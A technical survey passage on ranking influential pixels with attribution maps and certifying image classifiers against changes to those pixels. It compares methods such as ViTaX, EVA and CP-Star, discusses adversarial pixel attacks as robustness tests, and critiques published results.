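*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across photographs and recording the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the most probable label to "tennis ball".

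The method measures the effect of a large change, so it can detect a pixel's influence even where the gradient is zero. But it uses only one replacement value, and Fel and colleagues note that a pixel which already has that value will appear unimportant. In the example, replacing b with +1 reveals the drop of 1.6, but replacing it with −1 does not. Grey squares also usually change pixels by much more than the budget ε.

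A version for certification would raise and lower each pixel by ε and record the larger drop. That takes 1,568 classifications for an MNIST digit. Since each drop comes from a permitted image, the result can underestimate cᵢ but never overestimate it.

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal feature maps instead of pixels. These are small grids, and each records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For a class score f_y and feature maps A¹, A², and so on, the method averages the gradient over each map's Z cells and uses the averages as weights:

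αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f_y/∂Aᵏ (summed over the cells of map k)

score = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works only on convolutional networks, so Fel and colleagues could not apply it to their MNIST classifier, which has no convolutional layers.

The score map is the same size as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG. Stretching it over a 224-by-224 photograph turns 196 scores into 50,176, and each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The order of pixels within a block comes from interpolation, not from measuring the pixels. If k is 20, the influential set will be a small cluster around the map's peak. Certifying whole blocks makes more sense, but one block of a colour photograph contains 768 values that can vary.

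The final ReLU is another problem for certification. Selvaraju and colleagues include it to keep only regions that support the class, since regions with negative scores probably belong to other classes. But an attacker could strengthen those regions to help a rival class. The formula works for any differentiable output, so a user can apply it to the margin, omit the ReLU, and rank blocks by the absolute value of their scores.

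### Scores from verified bounds

A verifier can also produce the ranking. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in VeriX+, a tool that searches for small sets of pixels that keep the decision from changing when they are held fixed. For each pixel i, VeriX+ lets only that pixel vary by up to ε and computes a proven lower bound on the predicted class's score. A low bound indicates an influential pixel. The previous version set each pixel to zero or changed its value from x to 1 − x, which ignores ε.

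Wu and colleagues chose the predicted class's lower bound because it gave the best rankings in their experiments, which aimed to find a small protective set. For a restricted certificate, this bound has the same weakness as the rival's gradient. It ranks pixel p from the earlier table above pixel q, because p can lower the predicted class's score by 1.0 and q by only 0.4.

Bounding the margin removes this weakness:

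score(i) = m(x) − (lower bound on m when only pixel i varies).

This score is never smaller than cᵢ. In the flat-gradient example, it is 0.5 for a and 1.6 for b, so b ranks first without a choice of baseline or noise level. The method needs one bound computation per pixel, which means 784 for a digit and 50,176 for a 224-by-224 photograph. VeriX+ runs them in parallel. Another option, which takes less computation, is to compute one linear lower bound over the whole box and rank pixels by the absolute value of their coefficients. In the example, the straight line over the bend gives b a coefficient of −0.8 and a a coefficient of 0.5, so b again ranks first.

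Letting one pixel vary at a time cannot reveal interactions. EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), the method that Fel and colleagues propose, starts from the opposite end. It lets everything vary, then fixes one region u and measures how much that helps. Its basic quantity is the adversarial overlap, the highest proven upper bound on any rival's score minus the proven lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the overlap is below zero, no change within the budget can alter the decision. The score of a region is

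EVA(u) = overlap with all pixels free − overlap with u fixed.

The four-pixel example with an interaction illustrates the benefit. Its margin was 2 + 1.0a + 0.6b + 0.4c + 0.3d − 2·ReLU(−c − d − 1), and exact bounds on that margin give the following scores.

| Pixel | Largest drop alone | EVA score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| d | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Every single-pixel score puts a and b first, but EVA selects c and d, the pair that can flip the decision together.

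EVA fails when pixels duplicate each other. Suppose the margin is 1 − 1.5·max(0, a, b) for pixels a and b. Raising either pixel to 1 flips the decision, so fixing only one doesn't prevent the flip, and both score zero. Fel and colleagues prove that every pixel involved in the nearest adversarial change gets a positive score and all others get zero, but their proof assumes that there is only one nearest change, which isn't true of duplicated pixels. A user could also compute the single-pixel score and keep the pixels that rank high on either list.

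Loose bounds can also make a pixel seem influential when it is not. EVA subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true effect. On the two-pixel network from the first section, interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed margin of −1.6 with both pixels free and 0.4 with either one fixed. Both pixels therefore score 2.0, although fixing x₁ does not improve the true worst-case margin.

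The tightness of the bounds mattered in experiments. On MNIST, replacing interval arithmetic with a tighter combination of methods reduced EVA's average overlap from 4.58 to 1.55. The correlation between EVA's scores and the actual drop in the class's probability when pixels were replaced rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

### What the rankings cost

Fel and colleagues timed most of these methods on one graphics processor. They report the time in seconds for 500 images on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and for 100 images on ImageNet.

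| Method | Work per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 gradient | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 1 gradient | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 100 gradients | 1.91 | 9.07 | 9.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 gradients | 1.77 | 7.19 | 8.39 |
| Occlusion | 49 replaced regions | 0.04 | 1.13 | 4.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial gradient | n/a | 0.39 | 0.18 |
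| EVA | 145 bound computations | 1.29 | 12.7 | 6,454 |

EVA is practical on the small networks partly because it scores the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels. It computes the overlap with all pixels free once per image, then does one more computation per cell. On ImageNet, it took about a minute per image even with a shortcut. The shortcut samples changed images to estimate the range of values at a late layer of the network, and applies verified bounds only from there to the output. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the final bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

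Every other method in the table takes almost no time compared with verifiers that run for several minutes on one image. Integrated gradients from both edges of the budget take a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a single gradient instead.

### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest cut-off is a fixed k. It keeps the verifier's workload predictable and makes certificates for different images easy to compare, but k does not indicate how much damage the remaining pixels can do. A fixed percentage of pixels has the same drawback. Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of their maps, about 2,500 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph, to mark where an object was. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum for a similar purpose, also unrelated to robustness.

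Selecting pixels by a fixed share of the total attribution requires a meaningful total. Integrated gradients have one because they satisfy completeness, but a plain gradient map does not. Even with integrated gradients, positive and negative scores can cancel. In the flat-gradient example with a baseline of +1 for both pixels, a scores −0.5 and b scores 1.6, so b accounts for 145% of the total. Using absolute values prevents shares above 100% but gives up completeness.

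Selecting pixels that account for a large share of the influence doesn't guarantee robustness either. In the additive four-pixel example, a and b account for 70% of the amount by which the pixels can lower the margin, yet changing c and d as well flips the decision. Pixels can be safely excluded only if their combined effect is smaller than the margin that remains, and no fixed percentage ensures that.

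An optimiser can also choose how many pixels to include. SEAMS, the method Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for a mask of pixels that preserves the network's output when distorted and blurred copies of the image replace the rest. It adjusts the mask's size during the search and penalises large masks. The resulting pixels are sufficient to preserve the output, but they are not necessarily the ones that can change it. Trędowicz and colleagues note that a pixel can have a large gradient even though other parts of the image carry the same information, and that a pixel with a small gradient can be necessary. Such a mask suits a complement certificate better than a restricted one.

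ViTaX keeps the largest set of top-ranked features for which the verifier can prove robustness against the chosen rival, so the set's size is computed rather than fixed in advance. A larger set does not always mean a more robust image. In the flat-gradient example, the faulty ranking puts a first and yields a certified set of one pixel. The correct ranking puts b first, so the proof fails immediately and the set is empty. The empty set is more informative, because b alone can flip the decision. A ranking that starts with harmless pixels can produce a large certified set on a fragile image, and in ViTaX's comparison, random rankings often produced very large sets.

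## How is the largest certifiable set of influential pixels found?

ViTaX, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels a verifier can certify. A verifier that can certify the top 50 pixels may also certify the top 60, but on most images it fails once enough pixels are included.

### The search

ViTaX takes an image, a budget and a rival class chosen by the user. It ranks the pixel values by the size of the rival score's gradient, then looks for the longest prefix of the ranking (the top u values, for the largest possible u) that it can certify. For each length it tries, it takes three steps:

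1. Let the top u values vary within the budget and hold all others at their original values.
2. Compute the range of every class's score over the resulting box.
3. Accept the prefix if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of the rival.

After accepting a prefix it tries a longer one, and after rejecting a prefix it tries a shorter one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the search with 16 features, numbered from most to least sensitive. The solver rejects all 16, then rejects the first 8, accepts the first 4, rejects the first 6 and accepts the first 5, so the search returns features 1 to 5. Their printed algorithm starts at the midpoint instead of the full set and needs only four solver calls, which reject the first 8, accept the first 3, accept the first 5 and reject the first 6.

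An MNIST digit with 784 pixels takes nine or ten calls, whereas adding one pixel at a time could take 784. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 192 times as many values but takes only 17 or 18 calls.

Some calls are harder than others, though. The first one on the photograph frees 75,264 values, which is close to the problem the restriction was meant to avoid. ViTaX treats an inconclusive result as a rejection, so a failed first call wastes time but doesn't cause a false certificate. Starting with one pixel and doubling would avoid the largest calls. If the largest certifiable set had 121 pixels, this search would test 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, then search between 64 and 128. That would take 14 calls instead of ten, but none would free more than 128 pixels.

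### Comparing score ranges instead of margins

For the second step, ViTaX uses NNV, the verification tool from the first section. NNV represents a region as a star set, which Tumlin and colleagues define as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the linear constraints Pα ≤ q limit how far a point can move along them. For a prefix of u pixels, c is the original image, and each free pixel adds one direction whose coefficient α lies between −ε and ε. A weighted sum maps one star set to another without approximation. At an unstable ReLU, NNV's Exact Star method splits the set in two, while Approx-Star keeps a single, slightly larger set.

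The final star set captures how the class scores vary together, but ViTaX loses that information when it reduces the set to one interval per class. On the two-pixel network from the first section, these intervals overlap when both pixels are free, but not when only one is. ViTaX therefore returns a single pixel, even though the full certificate holds for that image. A more precise solver would not change this result, because the overlapping intervals are already exact.

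ViTaX can return an empty set even when the image is robust. In the earlier example, pixel p moves the scores of the predicted class and the rival equally. If those scores start at 3 and 1.5, a budget of 1 gives ranges of 2 to 4 and 0.5 to 2.5. The ranges overlap, so ViTaX rejects p, although p never changes the margin. The rival's gradient puts p first in the ranking, so every longer prefix contains p and fails too. If the only other pixel is q, which can lower the margin by at most 0.8, no allowed change to either pixel or both can change the decision. This contradicts the claim by Wang and colleagues that an empty set arises only when the network is fragile at that image.

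The remedy is to bound the margin (the difference between two scores) directly, as the verifier of De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban does. With a star set this takes less work, because minimising the margin takes one linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), while finding the lower end of one score's interval and the upper end of the other's takes two.

The proof covers only the chosen rival. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the network recognises a 50 kph sign and the rival is the sign that ends an 80 kph limit, but according to the solver, the selected pixels were not robust against the 60 kph sign. The reachable set already contains the scores of all classes, so a user can compare the predicted class with every other rival on the same pixels without rerunning the reachability analysis. Each failed comparison would identify a rival that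 the certificate does not cover.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets, MNIST and GTSRB. For MNIST they used a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For this dataset they used colour images of 28 by 28 pixels and a network with one convolutional layer and 85% accuracy. They compared the results with those of VeriX, a formal method that searches for a small set of pixels to hold fixed.

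| | ViTaX, MNIST | VeriX, MNIST | ViTaX, GTSRB | VeriX, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 121.47 | 472.30 | 30.57 | 764.97 |
| Time per image (s) | 11.89 | 699.91 | 47.23 | 1,536.34 |
| Fidelity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Freezing test | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

**Fidelity** measures how far the selected pixels can push the image towards the rival. If x′ is the image after the worst allowed change to those pixels, y the predicted class and t the rival, then

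fidelity = [f_t(x′) − f_t(x)] / f_y(x) − Σₖ max(0, f_k(x′) − f_t(x′)) / f_y(x),

where k runs over the remaining classes. The first term is the rise in the rival's score as a share of the predicted class's original score. The second is a penalty for any other class that ends up above the rival.

High fidelity is good evidence that the selected pixels influence the rival's score, but it doesn't measure safety, because a network that is easier to push towards the rival also gets a higher value. The paper's headline improvement of more than 30% comes from GTSRB, where Anchors, a sampling method the researchers adapted for the comparison, reached a fidelity of 0.57. On MNIST the lead was much smaller. TSA, an optimisation method that pushes the image towards the rival but stops before the decision flips, reached 0.52 in a hundredth of a second. However, it changed 514 pixels on average and provided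 no proof.

**The freezing test** keeps the selected pixels and replaces all the others with values from images of the rival class. The researchers repeated this 500 times per image and recorded how often the network did not switch to the rival, so a wrong answer in a third class also counts as a success. The scores of 0.97 and 0.70 describe the opposite situation from the certificate, which covers changes to the selected pixels while the rest stay fixed.

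The comparison has no control that freezes an equal number of random pixels, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of pixels contributed. The test barely distinguishes the methods on MNIST, where all six scored between 0.93 and 0.99, including Anchors, which froze only 42 pixels on average.

ViTaX is 59 times as fast as VeriX on MNIST and 33 times as fast on GTSRB, but the two methods solve different problems. VeriX has to rule out every rival class and calls its verifier about once per pixel. On MNIST, its time works out to roughly 0.9 seconds per call, compared with about 1.2 seconds for ViTaX. ViTaX is faster overall because it makes fewer calls, since it only looks for a cut-off in a fixed ranking.

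The set sizes are not comparable either. VeriX reports the pixels that must stay fixed, 472 on average, so its proof lets the other 312 vary and holds against all nine rivals. ViTaX lets 121 pixels vary, and its proof holds against one rival. Neither proof is simply stronger, because ViTaX varies the pixels ranked as most influential, while VeriX tends to free the least influential. The paper's results table marks lower as better for both, even though a smaller set means that more pixels may change under VeriX and fewer under ViTaX.

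### Is a smaller certified set better?

The search returns the largest prefix it can certify, although Wang and colleagues call this set minimal. They explain that the set is large when the image is robust and small or empty when it is fragile, so a large set is the better result for a user who wants a robust decision.

Their results for pairs of digits support this reading, because the sets are smallest where the digits are easiest to confuse. They averaged the set size, as a percentage of all pixels, for every combination of original digit and rival. For a 4, the sets were smallest against the rival 9, at 9.6%, and next smallest against 6, at 14.9%. For a 1, the rival 7 gave 5.8%, and for a 5, the rival 3 gave 6.3%. A 0, which has no close lookalike, had sets of 21% to 27% against every rival.

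Set size also depends on the budget. For one MNIST digit, a 3 with 8 as the rival, the set shrank as the budget rose from 0.059 to 0.216. Wang and colleagues describe a larger budget as narrowing the explanation to the most critical pixels. They acknowledge that ViTaX gives no automatic guidance on choosing the budget, so a set size means little unless the budget is stated with it.

The choice of solver matters too. On a smaller MNIST network, the researchers ran the same search with several of NNV's methods, including Relax-Star, a looser version of Approx-Star that solves fewer linear programs, and CP-Star, which is based on sampling.

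| Solver | Time (s) | Average set size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Star | 30.71 | 129.66 | 0.220 |
| Approx-Star | 2.04 | 111.46 | 0.218 |
| Relax-Star, 85% | 2.00 | 109.91 | 0.217 |
| CP-Star | 52.18 | 130.28 | 0.211 |

Approx-Star returned 18 fewer pixels than Exact Star on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that because Approx-Star is more conservative, the search may find a smaller and more critical set. A simpler explanation is that Approx-Star failed to prove robustness for longer prefixes that Exact Star could certify. If smaller sets were better, the loosest solver in the table would be the best one. Approx-Star is still a sensible choice, because it runs 15 times faster than Exact Star and its set is 14% smaller.

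A smaller set is a good sign only when the image, budget and solver stay the same and the ranking changes. In that case, a ranking that reaches a failing prefix sooner has probably put more damaging pixels first. Wang and colleagues compared the rival's gradient with integrated gradients and a random order. The rival's gradient gave the smallest sets on both datasets and the random order gave the largest, which is evidence that the rival's gradient ranks pixels better than chance.

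The result is weaker evidence that the gradient beats integrated gradients. Part of the gradient's advantage may come from the interval test, which penalises any pixel that widens the rival's range, whether or not the pixel changes the margin. The rival's gradient ranks those same pixels first. Attacking the first rejected prefix would help to explain the rejection. If the attack finds an image that the network assigns to the rival, the pixels are dangerous, but if a strong attack repeatedly fails, loose bounds become the more likely reason.

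### When binary search misses the longest prefix

Binary search requires that if one prefix fails, every longer prefix fails too. The basic test meets this condition if the ranges are exact, because freeing more pixels then cannot raise the predicted class's lower bound or reduce the rival's upper bound.

ViTaX also has an optional dominance condition, which requires the chosen rival's upper bound to exceed every other rival's upper bound. These bounds rise as more pixels become free, so the condition can switch between true and false. Suppose the predicted class always scores 12, the chosen rival starts at 1 and another class starts at 2. Three pixels, in ranked order, can raise the chosen rival's score by 4, 3 and 2, and the second pixel can also raise the other class's score by 7.

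| Pixels free | Rival's upper bound | Other class's upper bound | Dominance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | fails |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | holds |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | fails |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | holds |

The search accepts the first pixel, rejects the first two together, and stops with one, although all three together would have passed. Wang and colleagues' soundness theorem includes the dominance condition and states that the search returns the longest passing prefix, but the search does not do so in this example. It guarantees only that the next longer prefix fails.

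When no pixels are free, the condition holds only if the chosen rival already has the second-highest score. This requirement fits poorly with the purpose of ViTaX, which is to let a user examine a dangerous rival even when a harmless one is closer. The reported experiments used only the basic test, so this problem does not affect their results.

An incomplete solver can also break the assumption, because it may fail on one prefix and succeed on a longer one. The theorem assumes a complete solver, but the main experiments used Approx-Star and CP-Star, which are both incomplete. Approx-Star is sound, so the returned set still has a valid proof, but a longer prefix might have one too. A user could test a few longer prefixes after the search ends and keep any that pass.

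### Larger networks and the sampling-based solver

Wang and colleagues switched to CP-Star for five deeper or more complex networks, because NNV's deterministic methods often struggle with such architectures. They averaged their results over ten images per network. The images were still 784-pixel MNIST digits, so the experiment tests larger networks but not larger images.

| Network | Parameters | Set size at ε ≈ 0.10 | Set size at ε ≈ 0.22 | Time at ε ≈ 0.10 (s) |
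|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 15,634 | 476.4 | 237.5 | 56.89 |
| ResNet-Tiny | 10,738 | 270.3 | 68.6 | 58.52 |
| ResNet-Small | 173,850 | 463.3 | 177.2 | 60.80 |
| ResNet-Large | 693,802 | 421.1 | 90.5 | 63.74 |
| Inception | 490,954 | 124.8 | 55.2 | 66.71 |

The time hardly changes with the size of the network, because CP-Star runs the network on random images from the box and estimates the range of the scores, rather than analysing the layers in detail. CP stands for conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding new observations using earlier ones.

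Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the simplest version. A first batch of random images fixes a centre and a typical spread for each score. For each image in a second batch, the method records R, the largest deviation of any score from its centre, measured in units of that score's spread. It sorts these values and sets the ranges just wide enough to cover the ℓ-th smallest. With m images in the second batch and an allowed miss rate of δ, the guarantee is

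Pr[ Pr(R_new ≤ R_ℓ) > 1 − δ ] > 1 − betacdf₁₋δ(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ),

where betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. The inner probability is the coverage, the share of new random images whose scores stay inside the ranges. The outer probability is the confidence that the second batch was not misleading.

With 8,000 images and the second-largest deviation as the limit, the coverage is at least 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. If the true coverage were lower, at most one of the 8,000 samples would have fallen among the most extreme 0.1% of possible images. On average eight should fall there, and the chance of getting one or none is about 0.3%.

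More elaborate versions give tighter ranges by approximating the network with a simpler function whose reachable set is known, then enlarging that set to cover the approximation error measured on samples. The *Conformal Prediction Setup* documentation from VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV, describes training a small linear or ReLU model as the simpler function. Hashemi and colleagues, whose paper Wang and colleagues cite for CP-Star, avoid this training by projecting each output onto the convex hull of previously sampled outputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

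The result covers random images, but an attacker does not choose images at random. Suppose a margin starts at 50 and each of 100 pixels can add anything between −1 and 1. An attacker who makes every pixel contribute −1 lowers the margin to −50. If the contributions vary independently and uniformly, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 5.8. Even thousands of samples would then rarely include a margin below 25, so ranges fitted to them could easily pass the test although the decision is not robust. A trained linear model would expose the problem in this case, because it would learn the margin's formula and NNV would bound that formula over the whole box. It could still miss a sharp dip in the margin that random images almost never reach.

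Tumlin and colleagues state that a CP-Star set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so any analysis that includes a CP-Star step gives a probabilistic verdict. The sets in the table for larger networks therefore lack restricted certificates in the sense of a proof covering every allowed change, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as formally grounded.

In the solver comparison, CP-Star's average set was slightly larger than Exact Star's, at 130.28 pixels against 129.66. Exact Star finds the longest prefix that truly passes the interval test, so if both averages cover the same images, CP-Star must have accepted at least one prefix that fails it. Failing the test does not prove that the decision can flip. The sampling estimate was close to the exact answer on that small network, but it was not always conservative.

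Repeated calls also lower the overall confidence. NNV defaults to 99% coverage and 99% confidence per call. The search makes up to ten calls and keeps the longest prefix that passes, so the guaranteed confidence that no call was misleading falls to 90%. Requiring higher confidence from each call solves this but takes more samples. When Tumlin and colleagues checked three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, they needed 9,230 samples per property for 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. Each property took about two minutes.

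Probabilistic verdicts can still be useful when no deterministic method finishes. They suit random sensor noise better than attacks, provided the noise resembles the distribution used for sampling. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* lists the need for such a distribution as a limitation of the method. Hashemi and colleagues used a uniform distribution and left the worst-case distribution for future work.

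### Pixel subsets chosen without attribution

ViTaX appears to be the only published method that uses an attribution map to choose pixels and then certifies the classifier's decision against changes to those pixels alone. Trędowicz and colleagues attack the top 5% of attributed pixels but don't certify the decision against changes to them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) labels each pixel as important or unimportant and certifies that this label, rather than the classifier's decision, stays the same when the image changes slightly. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban certify the decision against changes to the pixels outside the explanation. Most of the evidence about ViTaX's approach therefore comes from one paper and from small images.

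Proofs more often cover pixel subsets chosen by other rules. Hashemi and colleagues give an example for segmentation networks, which assign every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. They randomly selected some of the pixels with values above 150 in every colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and let an adversary darken them. In their illustrations, the selected pixels made up 1% or 6% of the image. For a street scene from the CamVid dataset, 6% meant 41,472 pixels with three colour values each.

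Anyone can check a brightness rule without access to the network, and the rule describes a definite kind of damage. But there is no reason to expect the chosen pixels to affect the output most. The certificate covers only the darkening of those particular pixels, so a different random draw would need a new certificate.

The researchers ran their method on 200 test images per dataset, with networks of 5 to 15 million parameters. Average times were 5.6 minutes for lung X-rays, 9.8 minutes for retinal scans and 18.3 minutes for street scenes. Two deterministic verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on the same networks. For one street scene with 6% of the pixels free to change, the researchers checked the computed score ranges against a million more random images. Only about three in a million scores fell outside the ranges, and the observed scores spanned 53% of the ranges' width,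 so the ranges were conservative for random changes.

An earlier method from the same group, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, had to limit the number of changed pixels because it trained a small network on the perturbations and then analysed that network deterministically. The newer method also handles changes to the entire image, and its running time depends only slightly on how many pixels vary, so restricting the pixels saves little computation with a solver of this kind. The remaining reason to restrict them is that the chosen pixels matter more than the others. In ViTaX, whether they do depends on the attribution map.

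## Do attribution maps pick the pixels that can change the decision?

Testing an attribution map with attacks takes less computation than testing it with proofs. An attack that flips the decision by making small changes to the selected pixels S shows that S includes pixels that can change the decision. If changes outside S also flip it, the map has missed some. Researchers have run both kinds of attack since 2016, mostly for purposes other than certification.

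### Attacks that start from influence scores

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses influence scores to decide which pixels to change. Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, a 2025 paper on speeding up the attack, give the score of pixel i for a rival class t as

score(i) = |∂F_t/∂xᵢ| · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|,

where F_j is the predicted probability of class j. The score is zero if raising the pixel makes the rival less likely, or makes the other classes more likely in total. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the two factors are always the same size, so JSMA in this form simply ranks pixels by the slope of the rival's probability.

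With two classes, JSMA gives a score of zero to a pixel that raises both class scores equally, whereas ViTaX can rank that pixel first. ViTaX ranks pixels once, on the original image. JSMA changes two pixels at a time and then recomputes its pixel scores on the altered image, so it can find pixels that become influential only after others have changed.

An attack that doesn't use gradients also tends to change salient pixels. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) tested a random tenth of an image's pixels and kept those that lowered the true class's probability most. In each later round they tested the neighbours of the pixels they had just changed. On ImageNet the attack altered about 0.5% of the pixels. The top 10% of the gradient map contained just over 23% of the altered pixels on average, compared with 10% expected by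 chance, though most of them lay outside it.

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the link between influence and attacks more directly. Their tool, DeepCheck, treats a ReLU network as a computer program in which every ReLU is a branch. Running an image through the program shows which ReLUs are active. As long as none of them switches, the predicted class's score is a linear function of the pixels:

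f_y = C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … + Cₙxₙ + B.

The coefficient Cᵢ is the gradient of that score with respect to pixel i. DeepCheck can rank pixels by Cᵢ, by its absolute value, or by Cᵢxᵢ, which is gradient times input.

DeepCheck searches for an attack by freeing one or two pixels and using a constraint solver on a set of linear inequalities. These require every ReLU to keep its state, the freed pixels to stay within the valid range, and another class to score highest. A solution is an adversarial example. Because the freed pixels can take any valid value, this threat allows a much larger change per pixel than a small ε does.

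DeepCheck searched for two-pixel attacks on ten MNIST digits, one from each class, using a small network with 92% accuracy. It ranked the pixels by gradient times input and tested all 741 pairs among the top 39, which make up 5% of the image. Every digit had at least 48 two-pixel attacks. For nine of the ten digits, DeepCheck found an attack among the top four pixels, which form six pairs. For seven, the top two pixels were enough. The remaining digit, a 2, needed the top 19.

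FastJSMA extends attacks of this kind to full-sized photographs. It combines one gradient that suppresses the current class with another that promotes the alternatives, instead of computing a gradient for every class. Gao and colleagues compared it with JSMA, with a version of JSMA that weights classes by their probability, and with random pixels. The table gives the share of images that a ResNet18 network misclassified after each attack.

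| Pixels chosen by | CIFAR-10, 8 pixels | CIFAR-100, 8 pixels | ImageNet, 196 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| JSMA | 43.8% | 43.9% | out of memory |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% | 45.3% | 54.9% |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.6% | 49.8% | out of memory |

The 196 pixels are 0.39% of a 224-by-224 photograph. The random attack made changes of roughly similar overall size, so its much lower success rate is good evidence that influence scores help an attacker. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from which pixels each method chooses and how much from the direction in which it changes them.

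### Sufficient, necessary, or the worst of its size

These experiments show that an attack can often succeed by changing only the influential pixels. Two other claims are easily confused with this one, and they matter more to someone who relies on a restricted certificate.

- S is **sufficient** for an attack if changing only pixels in S can flip the decision. Cert(S) is then false.
- S is **necessary** if every attack within the budget must change at least one pixel in S. Cert(P∖S) is then true.
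- S is the **worst set of its size** if no other set of k pixels can flip the decision at a smaller budget.

If S is the worst set of k pixels, meaning the one that can flip the decision with the smallest budget, then a certificate on S covers every set of k or fewer pixels, because no such set can flip the decision with a smaller budget. Selecting pixels by influence would be justified if it found the worst set, but showing that S is sufficient to flip the decision doesn't establish that it is the worst. In the earlier four-pixel example with an interaction, a and b can flip the decision from a budget of 1.25, so they are sufficient at that budget. But c and d can flip it from about 0.85, so {a, b} is neither necessary nor the worst pair.

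S can also be the worst set of its size without being necessary for changing the decision. Suppose the margin is 1 and is linear in 1,000 pixels, ten with a slope of 1 and 990 with a slope of 0.1, and each pixel can change by up to 0.05. The ten strong pixels are the worst set of ten, but they can lower the margin by only 0.5, so a certificate on them holds and covers every other set of ten. The 990 weak pixels can together lower the margin by 4.95, enough to flip the decision.

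### Attacking the top 5% of a photograph

Trędowicz and colleagues tested sufficiency on photographs, as part of their evaluation of SEAMS. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step towards a wrong answer and cuts each pixel's change back to the budget. It could alter only the top 5% of pixels in each attribution map, about 2,500 per image. The targets were two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, with their standard public weights. Trędowicz and colleagues report these success rates at a budget of 8/255, or eight grey levels:

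| Ranking | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% |
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% |

DAVE and LeGrad are attribution methods for vision transformers. The paper describes a test on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of 81 images for ViT-B/16 and 85 for DeiT-III. If those counts are right, integrated gradients beat gradient times input on ViT-B/16 by one image, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

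The high rates matter more, because every successful attack disproves Cert(S). At 8/255, a restricted certificate on the top 5% by integrated gradients is impossible for nearly every ViT-B/16 image in the test and for at least 72% of the DeiT-III images. The remaining images are undecided. For networks like these, which weren't trained for robustness, leaving out 95% of the pixels doesn't remove the main obstacle to a certificate. The user would have to select far fewer pixels or accept a much smaller perturbation budget.

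Trędowicz and colleagues interpret the low rate for SEAMS as a sign that it selects more stable evidence. For a restricted certificate, however, a low rate is a reason to choose a different ranking, because robustness is easier to prove on pixels that do less damage when changed.

### Would random pixels have done as well?

The SEAMS test did not attack a random 5% of the pixels, or the 5% with the lowest attribution, on the same images as a control. If those attacks also succeeded 90% of the time, the result would be little evidence that the maps pick the pixels that can change the decision. An attacker who is allowed to change 2,500 pixels might not need to choose them carefully.

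*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a design that could supply the missing figure. Each image is attacked only within a randomly drawn subspace of d dimensions, and the success rate is averaged over the dataset for each d and ε. The results don't carry over directly to sets of pixels, because a random direction generally alters many pixels at once, but drawing random sets of k pixels instead would be a small change. The paper also notes that specially chosen subspaces can probably do better than random ones. Similarly, the pixels an attribution map picks have to be shown to do better than random pixels.

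Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, did include a random ranking. For a set S they define

ε*(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ changes the predicted class and δ is zero outside S.

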